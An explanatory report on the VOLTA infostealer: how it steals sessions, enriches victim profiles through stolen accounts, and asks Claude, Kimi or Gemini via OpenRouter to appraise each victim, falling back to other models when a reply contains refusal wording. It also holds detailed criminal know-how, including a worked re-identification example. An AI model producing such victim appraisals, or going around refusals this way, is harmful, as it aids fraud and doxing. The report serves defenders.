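# The VOLTA infostealer and its use of Claude, Kimi and Gemini to value stolen data

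## How infostealers work and why stolen data has to be sorted

An infostealer is malware that copies passwords, logged-in sessions, payment details and files from a computer and sends them to a criminal. VOLTA, a Windows infostealer that researchers at Cisco Talos described on 31 October 2026, collects mostly the same kinds of data as other infostealers. Unusually, it then uses a commercial AI model to estimate what the victim's assets are worth. A thief may want such an estimate because there has long been more stolen data for sale than anyone can read.

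### How the malware arrives and what it takes

Most victims install the malware themselves. Bilodeau and Bergeron (2026), in *Infostealers Doesn’t Discriminate*, examined 10,198 infections from 2025 for the security company Flare. They attributed 28% to games and entertainment, including cheats and mods, 27% to pirated software, and 11% to file-sharing pages, fake AI tools and utilities advertised as fixing a printer or cleaning up a PC. An AI model proposed the likely cause of each infection, so these shares are estimates. A second Flare dataset, which also relied on a model, shows a similar pattern. Ruellan (2026), in *Tracking What Works*, grouped 53,896 infections from the summer of 2025 by the product used as bait. Ten of the 9,309 product names accounted for about a third of the infections, led by KMS (a label for tools that activate Windows without a license) and Grand Theft Auto.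 The download often comes with instructions to switch off security software first.

The program needs no administrator rights and only has to run once. It packs the data it finds on each infected computer into a ZIP archive called a stealer log. A typical log holds the passwords from every browser profile, cookies, autofill data, browsing history, a list of installed software, the clipboard contents and a screenshot of the desktop at the moment of infection. Lumma, one of the most common infostealers, often adds files from the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders. According to Cloudflare's *Loot, load, and repeat* (2025), these files may include password lists or the recovery phrase for a cryptocurrency wallet.

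Some logs are very large. Bilodeau and Bergeron describe one from a family computer in Peru that held 1,068 leaked credentials, more than 17,000 cookies and over 22,000 browsing history entries. A younger family member had downloaded a tool for changing the look of items in the game Valorant, and the same log included the adults' professional accounts. In the whole sample, 59% of victims had financial data in their logs and 26% had some kind of access to company systems.

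### Why a session token can be worth more than a password

When someone logs in to a website, the site checks the password, and perhaps a code from the user's phone, once. It then gives the browser a session token, a small piece of data usually kept in a cookie, which the browser sends with each later request so that the user does not have to log in again. If someone copies the token and sends it from another computer, the site treats them as a user who has already passed the check. Help Net Security's *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* explains that a thief with a stolen session therefore avoids the second factor, such as the phone code, that a thief with only the password would still face.

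Boyton and Sancho argue in *From Stealers to Systems* that passwords are losing resale value as second factors become standard and passkeys spread. A passkey is a login secret that stays on the user's device, so a fake site cannot capture it. Criminals have shifted toward tokens as passwords lose value.

Stolen tokens eventually expire. Europol's *Steal, Deal and Repeat* (2025) describes stolen cookies as often valid for an extended period, while the Russian security company BI.ZONE gives a range of several hours to several days in CNews' *Свежие данные в логах стилеров подорожали почти на 13%* (2026). Both can be right because each service sets its own limits. Many tokens last long enough to be useful. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, analyzed a batch of logs from 5,871 computers that someone had posted on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August 2026, and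 found thousands of tokens that still worked.

A theft that came to light later that month shows the whole sequence. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, emailed some users that a "bad actor" had used common infostealers to take their Claude login sessions and was using up their paid allowance. Users might have noticed their usage limits refilling and then draining while they were away. A recipient posted the email on Reddit, and Search Engine Journal then printed it at length. It named Vidar, Lumma, StealC, RedLine and Acreed on Windows, and Atomic Stealer on a small number of Macs. Anthropic had no reason to believe the malware was connected with Claude or had arrived through it. The recipient traced the infection to a pirated game.

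Anthropic signed out the affected sessions, which made the stolen copies useless, and removed saved payment cards. It also refunded the charges it had identified as unauthorized, Kovacs reports in *Anthropic Warns Claude Users of Infostealer Malware Infections*. The company warned that these steps did not remove the malware, which users had to do themselves before they set new passwords or put a card back on the account. Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (2026) points out that a thief could also go beyond the monthly allowance by spending prepaid credits and, if the user had switched on automatic top-ups, triggering further purchases.

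VOLTA infected machines indiscriminately and took everything on them, and someone chose what to exploit only afterward. The email says someone had only now "started picking the Claude sessions out" of data the malware may have collected long before.

### Who writes the malware, who rents it and who buys the logs

Infostealer developers mostly rent out their malware. Customers pay monthly for a control panel with a builder, which produces a separate copy of the malware with each customer's settings. Some groups now take a commission instead. Boyton and Sancho followed one of them, the CLR Team, which let its recruits keep 85% of the proceeds and screened applicants with a few questions over Telegram. The program had more than 150 users and collected over 30,000 logs in six months. After Europol and Microsoft disrupted Lumma, the team replaced it in the panel with a rival infostealer, Rhadamanthys.

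Whoever runs the infections can exploit the logs, sell them one at a time through a shop, or sell subscriptions to a "cloud of logs", a private server or Telegram channel that gets new logs every day. Rapid7's *Inside Russian Market* (2025) found that three vendors had posted nearly 70% of the logs listed on Russian Market, a leading shop, since it began selling them in 2021.

Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026) lists the buyers as fraudsters, ransomware affiliates and initial access brokers, who specialize in gaining access to companies and selling that access. Fraudsters want bank accounts and wallets. For an infected user's employer, the likely consequences are ransomware, extortion, theft of intellectual property and fraud through the company's own email, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *The silent heist* (2024).

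| What is for sale | Price | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental of an infostealer | from $300 a month | 2026 | Bilodeau and Bergeron |
| One log on Russian Market | about $10 | first half of 2025 | Rapid7 |
| One log, average | $10–15 | August 2026 | CNews |
| Subscription to a cloud of logs | $250–300 a month | August 2026 | CNews |
| One company login from an access broker | a few hundred to several thousand dollars | May 2025 | Cloudflare |

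The profit comes from the price gap between the two rows for single logs and the last row. A $10 log may contain a login that a broker can sell for a hundred times as much, but most logs don't. Flare's *2026 State of Enterprise Infostealer Identity Exposure* (2026), which covers 18.7 million logs, put the share with access to a company's central login system at nearly 14% in November 2025. Buyers already pay for help in telling logs apart. BI.ZONE reports a glut of raw archives but strong demand for fresh and verified data, with prices for fresh logs up almost 13% in a year.

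Figures from two security companies make the glut plausible. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counted 7.4 million infected devices and 1.7 billion stolen credentials in the first half of 2026, or about 230 credentials per device. SpyCloud reported 13.2 million infections for 2025, with an average of only 50 credentials each, according to TechRound. The two companies evidently count credentials differently, so the infection totals, which both run to millions a year, are the safer guide to scale.

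Prices once followed a cruder logic. Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley (2023), in *Malware Finances and Operations*, collected about half a million listings posted between 2019 and 2022 on Genesis Market, a shop that the FBI seized in April 2023. Half of the victims were on offer for $5 or less. The asking price rose with the number of compromised accounts, roughly as

Price = 0.05 × services + 6.26

so a log with 20 more accounts in it cost about a dollar more. The victim's country had no effect. The formula has a term for how many accounts a log holds and none for what is in them, which makes sense for a seller who has not looked. These were asking prices from a market that no longer exists, and they are useful mainly as a baseline. Boyton and Sancho describe a move since then from pricing by volume to pricing by value, and pricing by value means that somebody, or something, has to work out the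 value.

### The sorting problem

A criminal who spends five minutes on each log would need about 830 hours to read 10,000 of them, or roughly five months of full-time work. At the same pace, the CLR Team's 30,000 logs, which came in over half a year, would take 2,500 hours. Five minutes is only an illustrative assumption, and it would be far too little for the family computer in Peru. Tokens also expire during the sorting. One person working an eight-hour day gets through 96 logs, so a session that lasts two days expires before that person reaches the 200th log.

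So nobody reads most logs closely, and the way they are traded is consistent with this. An older study, TrendAI's *Cybercriminal Cloud of Logs*, attributed the rental of whole collections to the amount of data, which was probably more than any single group could use. Europol's 2025 report lists unanalyzed logs as a commodity in their own right, according to Flare's *Steal, Deal, and Repeat*.

Criminals had ways of sorting stolen data long before language models. The simplest is to search for keywords, and Enterprise Security Tech gives "admin", "vpn" and "bank" as examples. Lumma includes details in the archive's name, such as the victim's country and any cryptocurrency wallets present. Buyers on Russian Market can filter by location, operating system, malware family and vendor, and can search for logs with a login to a particular domain, such as a bank's or an employer's. Other criminals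 pay someone to do the searching. SC Media's *Underground services offer targeted credential searches from infostealer data* (2026) summarizes Flare's analysis of 470 forum posts about sellers who will search their collections for a named company, platform or country. Their customers often complained of invalid or duplicate results.

All of these methods only match text. A search for a bank's domain finds everyone who has an account there, but it doesn't show who has money in it. It also can't distinguish a receptionist's computer from the owner's. To judge these things, someone has to look at the employer, the browsing history and the installed software together, which takes about five minutes per computer, and nobody has time to do that.

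A large language model can attempt to sort stolen data. These models are AI systems that are trained on vast amounts of text and respond to written requests. Examples include Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Most people use them through a chat window, but programs can use them too. A program sends a request over the internet to the company's servers, along with an API key, a secret code that identifies the account to bill. It gets back text that it can save or pass on. The program can repeat the request for each new file without a person present.

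API keys also turn up in stealer logs and are worth stealing, but they give a thief different access from a session token. Someone with a stolen Anthropic key can run up charges and reach files uploaded to the key's workspace, but cannot read the owner's Claude conversations. A working browser session could expose those conversations, along with uploads and projects, as Alon Gal of the security company Hudson Rock explains in Help Net Security's *Criminal marketplace sells infostealer logs with AI-written profiles of their owners* (2026).

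Hudson Rock found the marketplace in that headline in November 2026 and chose not to name it. The marketplace sells each log with a profile written by an AI model, which infers who owns the computer, where that person works and which accounts are worth having. Buyers can search the profiles in ordinary language. Prices start at $0.25, and one $10 listing was for a workstation at a Canadian eye clinic that the profile placed at the front desk. Hudson Rock confirmed that some of the data was real and less than a day old, but it did not verify the operator's claim of tens of millions of logs or confirm that anyone had bought one.

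It is harder to say whether the profiles are any good. In their own study, Bilodeau and Bergeron used a model in much the same way, to build profiles of victims from logs, and they caution that getting reliable and reproducible results is much harder than it looks. The marketplace also gives its listings numerical scores without showing how it calculates them. The listing for a computer from a defense contractor's household scored 100 out of 100 and was priced at $9, a dollar less than the listing for the clinic's front desk.

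## What Cisco Talos reported and on what evidence

The marketplace that Hudson Rock found adds AI-written profiles to data that someone has already stolen. VOLTA is designed to request its profile earlier, while still running on the victim's computer, so that the thief receives the data and the assessment together. Nearly everything public about VOLTA comes from Ryan Fetterman, a researcher at Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco. Talos examined one copy and did not trace whether anyone has used it in an attack.

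### One blog post and one interview

Cisco Talos lists Fetterman's post, "Appraisal by AI: Model-driven victim prioritization in the VOLTA infostealer", under 31 October 2026 in *threat spotlight*, the section of its blog for notable attacks and malware campaigns. Wired had the story first, according to Infobae's *Un virus que roba contraseñas usa chatbots de IA* (2026). An Albanian article, *Malware-i VOLTA vjedh kredenciale dhe portofola kripto*, says the report appeared in Wired's Kernel Panic newsletter. Wider coverage began on 2 November, when Help Net Security's *AI-powered infostealer picks out the most profitable parts of your stolen data* (2026) quoted Fetterman at length. New articles were still coming out on 25 November, but the Talos listing had no second post on VOLTA by then.

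The articles all rest on one analysis. They repeat the post, the Wired interview or each other, so the amount of coverage is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence.

The Talos post is fairly detailed, though. Fetterman gives the names of the files VOLTA creates, the order in which it tries three AI models and a numerical setting fixed in its code. Another laboratory with the same file could check all of this, and a mistake would be embarrassing. Cisco describes Fetterman as a former leader of SURGe, the research group of the software company Splunk, with a particular interest in where AI and security meet. Cisco also sells security products, and less than six weeks before the post, Talos had released the tool that found VOLTA, so it had a reason to present the find as striking. That is a reason for caution about VOLTA's wider significance, more than about what the code does.

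### How Talos found the sample

Cisco Talos announced the tool, CAIRN, on 22 September 2026 as a toolkit for hunting, classifying and tracking malware with built-in AI. CAIRN is open source, so other researchers can run the same kind of search.

A program that calls an AI model usually contains the address of a model provider's service, written instructions for the model, and code that decides what to do with the reply. CAIRN looks for these traces, which Talos calls "cognitive artifacts", according to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026). It also looks for messages that some malware authors include to mislead the AI scanners defenders use on suspicious files.

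CAIRN works from metadata, the recorded facts about a file, so researchers don't have to download or run any malware. This removes the risk of infection and makes it practical to go through a large collection. The metadata includes who submitted the file, which internet domains it refers to, which AI provider it uses, and its import hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the list of outside functions that a program calls. Two files with the same import hash often share code or came out of the same build process, so a researcher who has found one suspicious file can use its hash to look for related files.

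CAIRN sorts the files it finds into three tiers. The lowest tier is for any file that contains AI-related text. This is weak evidence, since malware that only poses as a popular AI app would also qualify. The middle tier is for files with combinations of traces that suggest a working connection to a model. Talos reserves the top tier for confirmed, named malware families.

All three tiers classify files rather than measure attacks. A record that someone submitted a file does not show why. The submitter might be a victim, a security company, a researcher or the malware's author checking whether antivirus programs recognize it. A metadata search also can't establish that a program works. CLOSEDQUORUM, the first malware that Talos published from CAIRN, contained placeholder API keys, so Talos could confirm its logic by reading the code but never saw it run from start to finish against a live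 target.

For VOLTA, too, Talos must have examined more than the metadata, because Fetterman describes how the code handles a model's reply. Fetterman also mentions credentials stored in the file, but the coverage leaves out whether they belonged to working accounts. This matters because a working Telegram channel would mean that somebody was ready to receive stolen data, while a dummy one would suggest a test.

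Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, concluded in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) that most AI malware consists of proofs of concept, security tests and submissions by other researchers. Of the 405 malware samples with some link to AI that Unit 42 collected, only 12 (3%) had turned up on computers protected by the company's Cortex XDR software.

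That figure is a good reason not to assume that VOLTA has victims, but it is not an estimate of the chance that it does. The 405 samples included malware that only borrowed an AI company's name. Cortex XDR also runs mainly in organizations, while VOLTA seems to be aimed at least partly at home computers, since it values Roblox accounts and reads food delivery orders. Somebody put a lot of work into the parts of VOLTA that have nothing to do with AI, and Fetterman's impression also suggests that it is more than a demonstration. Fetterman told Wired that VOLTA is "pretty mature as a stealer", in remarks that The Indian Express' *What is Volta-Autodoxer, new AI-enhanced malware profiling victims for hackers in seconds?* reprints.

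### Why Talos thinks VOLTA is for sale

Talos found signs that VOLTA comes from a builder, as many rented infostealers do. The program follows a template with six slots that someone fills in when producing a copy, with values such as a Telegram channel and API keys. According to Fetterman, this "suggests it's a builder model", in which the author sells access and each customer supplies their own values.

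Tom's Hardware's *New AI-driven Windows malware feeds stolen data to Claude* reports another feature that fits this reading. VOLTA reaches its AI models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models through one account. If a copy contains no OpenRouter key, it skips the AI step and still sends the stolen data over Telegram. A seller has to allow for customers without a key, whereas someone writing malware only for personal use would know whether they had one.

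Neither feature proves a sale. Programmers routinely keep settings separate from the rest of their code, and a thief working alone might do so out of habit or to switch between accounts. The six slots show that the author expected to make more than one copy, but not that a second person was involved. The inference is still reasonable, because infostealers are normally rented or sold to the people who use them.

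There is firmer evidence that other infostealers had customers. Gen Digital's *The Malware with a Secret Identity* reports that the security company's researchers collected 334 samples of an infostealer called Torg Grabber, compiled over three months. The samples contained more than 40 tags for different operators, some of them confirmed Telegram user IDs, and it is hard to explain so many operators without customers. UT Austin's *The new infostealer sorts its victims for you* reports that a seller calling himself Kontraktnik advertised Dolphin X, another infostealer that scores its victims automatically, on a cybercrime forum.

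An advertisement for VOLTA would show that someone is offering it, but not that anyone has bought it. A second copy with a different Telegram channel would also help, although one person can own two channels. Several copies with settings that clearly belong to unrelated people would nearly settle the question.

Fetterman told Wired that less sophisticated attackers are gaining access to more advanced capabilities. If VOLTA's author sells it, a buyer with little skill could receive ready-made assessments of victims over Telegram. Otherwise, VOLTA shows only what one fairly capable programmer decided to build.

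### What nobody has established

Fetterman told Wired that Talos had not traced whether VOLTA is in use in real attacks, and the Talos report names no confirmed victims, according to Infobae. Clubic's *Les pirates n’ont même plus besoin de trier leurs données volées* notes that Talos documents no active campaign and no route of infection. The main open questions are these:

| Question | What Talos has reported | Evidence that would help answer it |
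|---|---|---|
| Has VOLTA infected anyone? | No confirmed victims | Traces on a victim's computer, or OpenRouter's and Telegram's records |
| How does it spread? | No known route | A download, email or website that delivers it |
| Who wrote it? | No named person or group | A seller's account, or code shared with other malware |
| How many copies exist? | One examined | More samples with the same template |

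The absence of known victims is weak evidence that VOLTA has not been used. VOLTA deletes its own program file after running, so a victim may have nothing obvious to report. It contacts only services that belong to third-party companies, so investigators have no server run by the malware author to trace. Talos also did not look for attacks.

ITPro's *Infostealer uses LLMs to compile dossiers on victims* reports that VOLTA leaves behind a file called volta_debug.txt, which records what it took and whether its request to a model succeeded. One such file from a real victim's computer would answer the first question in the table. The file's name also raises the possibility that Talos caught VOLTA during development, since programmers keep debug logs mainly to find out why something went wrong. That is speculation, and finished programs often contain leftover debug logging.

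The code gives a rough idea of the author's intended victims. VOLTA searches for receipts from DoorDash, Grubhub and Walmart, among others, so it would be most useful against people in the United States. The Indian Express reports that it targets younger internet users. It looks for Roblox and Discord accounts, which fits that description, but also for cloud keys and Slack workspaces, which are more likely to belong to working adults. None of this shows who the author is or where they are based.

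### Errors in the coverage

Some coverage is more definite than the evidence allows. IT-Online's *New AI-powered infostealer ranks victims by the value of their stolen data* (25 November 2026) opens with the words "Criminals are using VOLTA", but nothing in Talos's findings supports this. The article includes statements from two Cisco employees, which could lead readers to think the company has confirmed attacks, but the opening sentence does not quote either of them.

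Talos's one-line summary of the post, that VOLTA "steals credentials, sessions, and cryptocurrency wallets," makes such a mistake easy. The present tense is the usual way to describe what a program does, but a reader can take it as a description of something that is happening to people. The summary also appears in a list where many of the other entries concern real campaigns.

Talos did not say how many devices VOLTA had infected or how it spreads, as TechRadar's *This new Windows malware steals all your data* notes. The published descriptions of VOLTA mention no function for locking files or demanding payment, though the TechRadar article suggests that ransomware, which does both, seems to be the end goal. Ransomware groups buy stolen logins, so they could end up with data from VOLTA, as they could with data from any infostealer.

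VOLTA sends the data through Telegram. The attacker would control a channel there, but Telegram runs the servers, so TechRadar is also wrong to write that the data goes to infrastructure controlled by the attacker. This matters because defenders often fight malware by blocking or seizing its author's servers, and Talos found none.

Two Italian articles contain errors about the AI models. Punto Informatico's *VOLTA ruba i dati degli utenti e chiede il valore all'AI* first gives the default model as Claude Opus 4.6, which is correct, and a few lines later as Claude Opus 5.5. The difference matters for judging Anthropic's current safeguards, because Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026 and a finding about it may not apply to later models. BitCity's *Cisco Talos* (2026) reports that VOLTA switches to another model when the answers are not accurate enough. According to Tom's Hardware, it switches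 when a reply contains refusal wording or is very thin, so a detailed but completely wrong answer would not trigger a switch.

Each copy of VOLTA runs on one computer and requests a ranking of one person's assets, starting with the easiest to turn into money. A criminal with 500 infected computers would get 500 separate assessments and would still have to compare them. Several headlines, including IT-Online's, nevertheless describe VOLTA as ranking its victims, and the phrase "victim prioritization" in Fetterman's title encourages that reading.

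## What VOLTA steals and how it builds a file on the victim

VOLTA runs once on the infected computer. It copies passwords, sessions and other data, uses some of the sessions to look up more about the victim online, and writes the main facts into a file. It then asks an AI model to assess the victim, sends the results to the criminal over Telegram and deletes itself.

### Collection

The table groups the stolen data by kind and draws on the lists in Fetterman's *Appraisal by AI* (2026) and Dutta's *VOLTA Malware Steals Gmail and Discord Sessions* (2026).

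| Kind of data | What VOLTA takes | Why a thief would want it |
|---|---|---|
| Browser data | Passwords, cookies and payment cards saved in Firefox and in Chrome-like browsers | To enter accounts and buy things |
| Cryptocurrency | Wallet recovery phrases and password-protected wallet vaults | To move the coins, usually for good |
| Games | Steam, Battle.net and Roblox accounts | To sell the accounts or the items in them |
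| Chat and email | Discord and Telegram sessions, Slack data, Outlook and Thunderbird profiles | To read messages or pose as the victim |
| Work credentials | Microsoft login tokens, keys to servers and cloud services | To get into an employer's systems |
| Wi-Fi | The password of every saved network | To see how the victim chooses passwords |
| Screen | Screenshots | To see what the victim was doing |

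Nearly all of this is ordinary for an infostealer. Fetterman calls it "the standard stealer haul", and reports on other malware support this. Morphisec's *RevStealer* describes an infostealer that takes screenshots and steals data from browsers, messaging apps, game launchers, a dozen password managers and more than fifty cryptocurrency wallets. IstroSec's *Inside a live StealC campaign* shows that StealC, one of the programs behind the theft of Claude sessions in August, has settings that turn screenshots, Steam theft and Outlook theft on or off. Fetterman's standard list also includes Wi-Fi passwords, which can be useful even to a thief too far away to join the victim's home network, because people put names and dates in them and reuse them elsewhere.

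Many cryptocurrency wallets keep their secrets in a vault, an encrypted file that opens with a password, so a thief who copies the vault still needs the password. According to Tom's Hardware, VOLTA tries to crack the vault while running on the victim's computer. Whether that works presumably depends on how strong the password is. A recovery phrase in an ordinary text file is more valuable to a thief, because anyone who has the phrase can rebuild the wallet without the password.

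The work credentials could do more damage than anything else in the table, because the harm may extend well beyond the person who installed the malware. Fady Younes, a cybersecurity director at Cisco, warns in IT-Online that one infected personal device can give attackers access to an employer's systems. Someone who checks work email on a gaming PC may have both a Roblox account and a Microsoft login token on it, and VOLTA takes both.

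### Enrichment

A conventional infostealer copies what it finds on the computer. VOLTA also uses stolen sessions to fetch facts from the victim's online accounts, a stage that Talos calls enrichment. Fetterman says in ITPro that this is what "really sets Volta apart" from commodity infostealers. The published accounts describe four kinds of information that it obtains:

- Receipts in the victim's Gmail from Amazon, DoorDash, Grubhub, PayPal, Uber Eats and Walmart, which VOLTA uses to confirm a home address.
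- Order histories from Uber Eats and DoorDash.
- More details about the victim's Discord account.
- An estimate of what the victim's Roblox items are worth, from Rolimons, a website that tracks their value.

A browser may have several addresses saved, such as an old apartment, a parent's house and the office, so the home address needs confirming. A recent receipt for an order sent to one of them is good evidence but far from proof, since people also have things delivered to work or send presents to friends. An order history is more informative because it shows where deliveries usually go. It also shows what the person eats and when they tend to be at home, which a list of passwords would not.

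The name VOLTA-AUTODOXER refers to this part of the program. Infobae explains that doxing means gathering someone's personal details and exposing them. VOLTA automates the gathering but, according to published descriptions, sends the details to its operator and does not post them.

A stolen bank password or wallet phrase is dangerous even without enrichment, although Tom's Hardware writes that enrichment "turns passive data into something dangerous". Enrichment saves criminals work but gives them no new access, since anyone with a working Gmail session could search the inbox for receipts by hand. VOLTA also searches early, during the infection, and stores the results. Someone who buys a log and opens it a week later may find that the Gmail session has expired.

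This makes the theft harder to undo. Signing out of every account makes the copied sessions useless, and a bank can replace a card, but neither step makes a home address or two years of dinner orders private again. *The VOLTA infostealer*, an episode of the Talos research group's podcast Talos Takes, treats collecting data from inboxes and order histories as a step beyond simple password theft, which seems right for privacy.

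### The evidence bundle

VOLTA then assembles its main findings in a text file named Identity_Report.txt. Talos calls the structured version an evidence bundle. According to Fetterman, it contains:

- the victim's location and home address
- the employer's name and internet domain (the part of a work email address after the @ sign)
- an estimated year of birth
- the last four digits of payment cards
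- the Slack workspaces that the victim belongs to
- the author information stored in documents
- signs of an iPhone backup on the computer
- the current value of the victim's Roblox account.

Slack is a chat service that many companies use, and each company or team has its own workspace, often under its own name. Office software stores an author's name inside each document, as Clubic's *Il existe un malware qui vole vos données* (2026) points out, so an old essay or invoice can identify the person who wrote it. An iPhone backup can hold copies of messages and photos, but the bundle records only that a backup seems to exist.

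The bundle summarizes the victim and is much smaller than the stolen data behind it. For example, VOLTA takes saved payment cards, but the bundle includes only four digits of each. Those digits aren't enough to make a payment, but they can make a fraudulent call from "the bank" sound real, because customers are used to hearing them from companies that do have their details. Younes makes the more general point in IT-Online that AI can help attackers decide "what personal detail will make a scam convincing".

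The year of birth is the only item that VOLTA infers. VOLTA's own code must make this estimate, because it is already in the bundle when the file goes to a model. Some of the profiling therefore happens without AI, and a criminal whose copy skips the AI step could still learn a good deal from the file.

### How small facts add up

An invented victim, Owen, shows why such a file is worth more than its parts. Owen installs what he thinks is a game mod on his laptop. His internet connection places the laptop in a city of 140,000 people. He belongs to a Slack workspace named after a local dental supplier with 40 employees. One of his usernames ends in 03, and a folder of university coursework has files from 2022 to 2025. Of the 31 orders in his delivery history, 26 went to one apartment and five, all around noon, went to an office across town.

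None of these facts says much alone. A city is not an address, and the 03 might be a lucky number. Put together, they are fairly specific:

- **Home.** Most of the food goes to the apartment, and an Amazon receipt has Owen's name above the same address.
- **Employer.** The five lunches went to the street where the dental supplier has its office. That makes it unlikely that Owen is in the Slack workspace only as a customer or a former employee.
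- **Age.** Someone born in 2003 would typically finish a first degree in about 2025. The coursework therefore supports reading the 03 as a birth year, which makes Owen 22 or 23.

If roughly one person in 70 was born in 2003, the city has about 2,000 residents of Owen's age. At the same rate, the dental supplier's 40 employees would include about 0.6 people born that year (40 ÷ 70). "Born in 2003 and works at the dental supplier" therefore probably describes only Owen, or at most Owen and one colleague. A stranger could identify Owen even without the name on the Amazon receipt.

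The same method can merge two people into one profile without anyone noticing. If Owen shares the laptop with an older brother, the Slack workspace could be the brother's and the coursework Owen's, and the bundle would describe a 23-year-old dental supply employee who does not exist. A bundle built from the family computer in Peru could easily attach a parent's employer to a child's age.

### Does VOLTA target young people?

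According to The Indian Express, Talos researchers think VOLTA targets "younger internet users with robust digital lives". They inferred this from the code, and nobody has identified any victims whose ages could confirm it.

This reading is based on the accounts that VOLTA looks for. Discord is a chat service that began among video game players, Steam is the largest shop for PC games, and Roblox is a platform for playing and making games, especially popular with children. A Roblox account can hold rare items that players trade for real money, so some young people own something worth stealing long before they have a credit card or a salary.

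Stealing Discord and Steam data is weak evidence of an interest in young victims, though, because infostealers with no such interest take it too. StealC has a setting for Steam, and RevStealer targets game launchers in general. Infostealers often arrive in game cheats and mods, so their authors can expect gamers among the victims. The Roblox valuation is stronger evidence, because adding a price lookup for one game platform suggests that the author expected to find Roblox accounts often enough to justify the work.

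The cloud keys and Slack workspaces still suggest working adults, and it would be odd to estimate victims' birth years if they were all young. VOLTA's author seems to have expected many victims to be gamers but written the program to rob anyone it infected. "Younger" may also mean people in their twenties, like Owen, who use the same laptop for games and work.

### Delivery and self-deletion

Once the bundle is ready and the request to a model has finished, VOLTA packs Identity_Report.txt and any reply into volta_dox.zip and sends it to the operator's Telegram channel. Clubic reports that the operator receives several archives, with the raw stolen data first and the model's verdict afterward. This seems to conflict with the same article's opening explanation, in which the AI analysis happens before VOLTA sends anything. In both versions, the operator receives the raw data and the summary.

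Criminals used Telegram this way well before VOLTA. Beazley Security and the research group SentinelLabs investigated a campaign that used PXA Stealer, an infostealer that first appeared in late 2024. Its operators stole more than 200,000 unique passwords and over 4 million browser cookies, and sold the data through a subscription business that ran on Telegram's automated tools. Telegram appeals to criminals because a channel is free, works on a phone and needs no maintenance.

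Finally, VOLTA deletes its own program file. This is also ordinary for an infostealer, and StealC has a setting for it. Once the data has been sent, the program has little further use, and a file left on the disk could help an antivirus company recognize other copies. The deletion can also mislead a victim who scans the computer the next day, finds no malware and concludes that nothing happened, while the stolen sessions still work. VOLTA does leave a log of what it took, so "traceless" is too strong a description of the design, though IT-Online quotes Talos employee Thorsten Rosendahl using it.

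### Why there is no server to seize

Many infostealers report to a command and control server, a computer that the criminals rent or have broken into. Once investigators find its address, companies can block it, and a court can order the hosting provider to hand over the machine. Seizing the server may stop the theft from every infected computer at once, and its records may show how many victims there are and who they are.

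VOLTA has no server of its own. According to Talos, it contacts only third-party services: Telegram for delivery, OpenRouter for the AI request, and services such as Gmail, DoorDash and Rolimons for enrichment. Police can't seize services like Gmail to stop it, and few households or companies could block all of them without disrupting daily life or work.

Counting victims is just as hard, because each company would see only part of the activity. DoorDash might have a record of someone opening a customer's order history, which customers often do themselves. OpenRouter would see requests billed to the operator's key, but nothing from copies that run without the AI step. Telegram is best placed to see the whole flow, since every delivery goes through it. The AI request also travels over the victim's internet connection, as Tom's Hardware notes, so its network address would lead back to the victim's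 home.

This arrangement makes the criminal dependent on companies that can close accounts. If Telegram shut down the channel in one copy of VOLTA, that copy could not deliver its data, although the operator could open a new channel and produce a new copy. Investigators can also use the accounts to identify their owners. Gen Digital used numeric tags in samples of Torg Grabber to trace eight of its operators to Telegram accounts with ties to Russian cybercrime, and used the Telegram bots' credentials to find the developers' accounts.

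## How VOLTA asks Claude, Kimi and Gemini to value the stolen data

VOLTA sends the finished evidence bundle to a commercial AI model with instructions to write a target assessment, a report on the victim's assets and security habits. It can try three models from three companies, all through one OpenRouter account.

### One account for three models

A programmer who wants to use Claude, Kimi and Gemini directly needs accounts with Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Google, each with its own API keys and bills. With OpenRouter, a model router, the programmer needs only one account and sends every request to the same address with the same key. Each request names a model, and OpenRouter passes the request to a company that runs that model, then returns the reply. The program can switch models by changing the name. OpenRouter offers hundreds of models, according to TechRadar.

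OpenRouter is a legal service that developers use to compare models or to keep an app working when one company has an outage. It lets each copy of VOLTA use one API key instead of three. It also puts another company between the criminal and the maker of the model, so Anthropic may know little about who is behind a request beyond what the text reveals.

A copy of VOLTA reaches all three models through one OpenRouter account, so it loses them all if OpenRouter closes that account. The key is inside the program, and Fetterman told Help Net Security that the encryption protecting such credentials is not meaningful, so an investigator who has a copy could probably work out which account to report.

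### Which models VOLTA uses, and in what order

VOLTA tries Claude Opus 4.6 first, then Kimi K2, then Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of them was new when Talos published its findings.

| Order | Model | Company | Release | Age on 31 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | nearly 9 months |
| 2 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | over 15 months |
| 3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | June 2025 | over 16 months |

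Tom's Hardware calls Opus 4.6 "an older model". It wasn't available until February 2026, so VOLTA's author must have finished this version after that. The code doesn't show whether the author set the models in the spring and never updated them, or had a reason to prefer older ones.

Fetterman describes the two backups as "smaller, and more permissive models". "Smaller" suits Gemini 2.5 Flash, which belongs to Google's line of faster and cheaper models. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but Anthropic does not publish the size of Opus 4.6, so it is harder to confirm that Kimi K2 is smaller. The backups may well be more permissive, but Talos has not published a comparison of how the three models respond to VOLTA's request. The order suggests that VOLTA's author wanted the most capable model but would settle for another.

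### What a temperature of 0.2 does

VOLTA also fixes the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its writing is. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature, T, adjusts the probabilities before the pick:

new probability = p^(1/T) ÷ (the sum of p^(1/T) over all the options)

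At a temperature of 1.0 nothing changes. At VOLTA's setting of 0.2, the formula raises each probability to the fifth power, which favors the likeliest option heavily. Suppose a model is deciding whether a victim's Roblox account is of low, medium or high value to a thief:

| Option | Probability at 1.0 | Probability at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 97% |
| Medium | 30% | 3% |
| Low | 10% | 0.01% |

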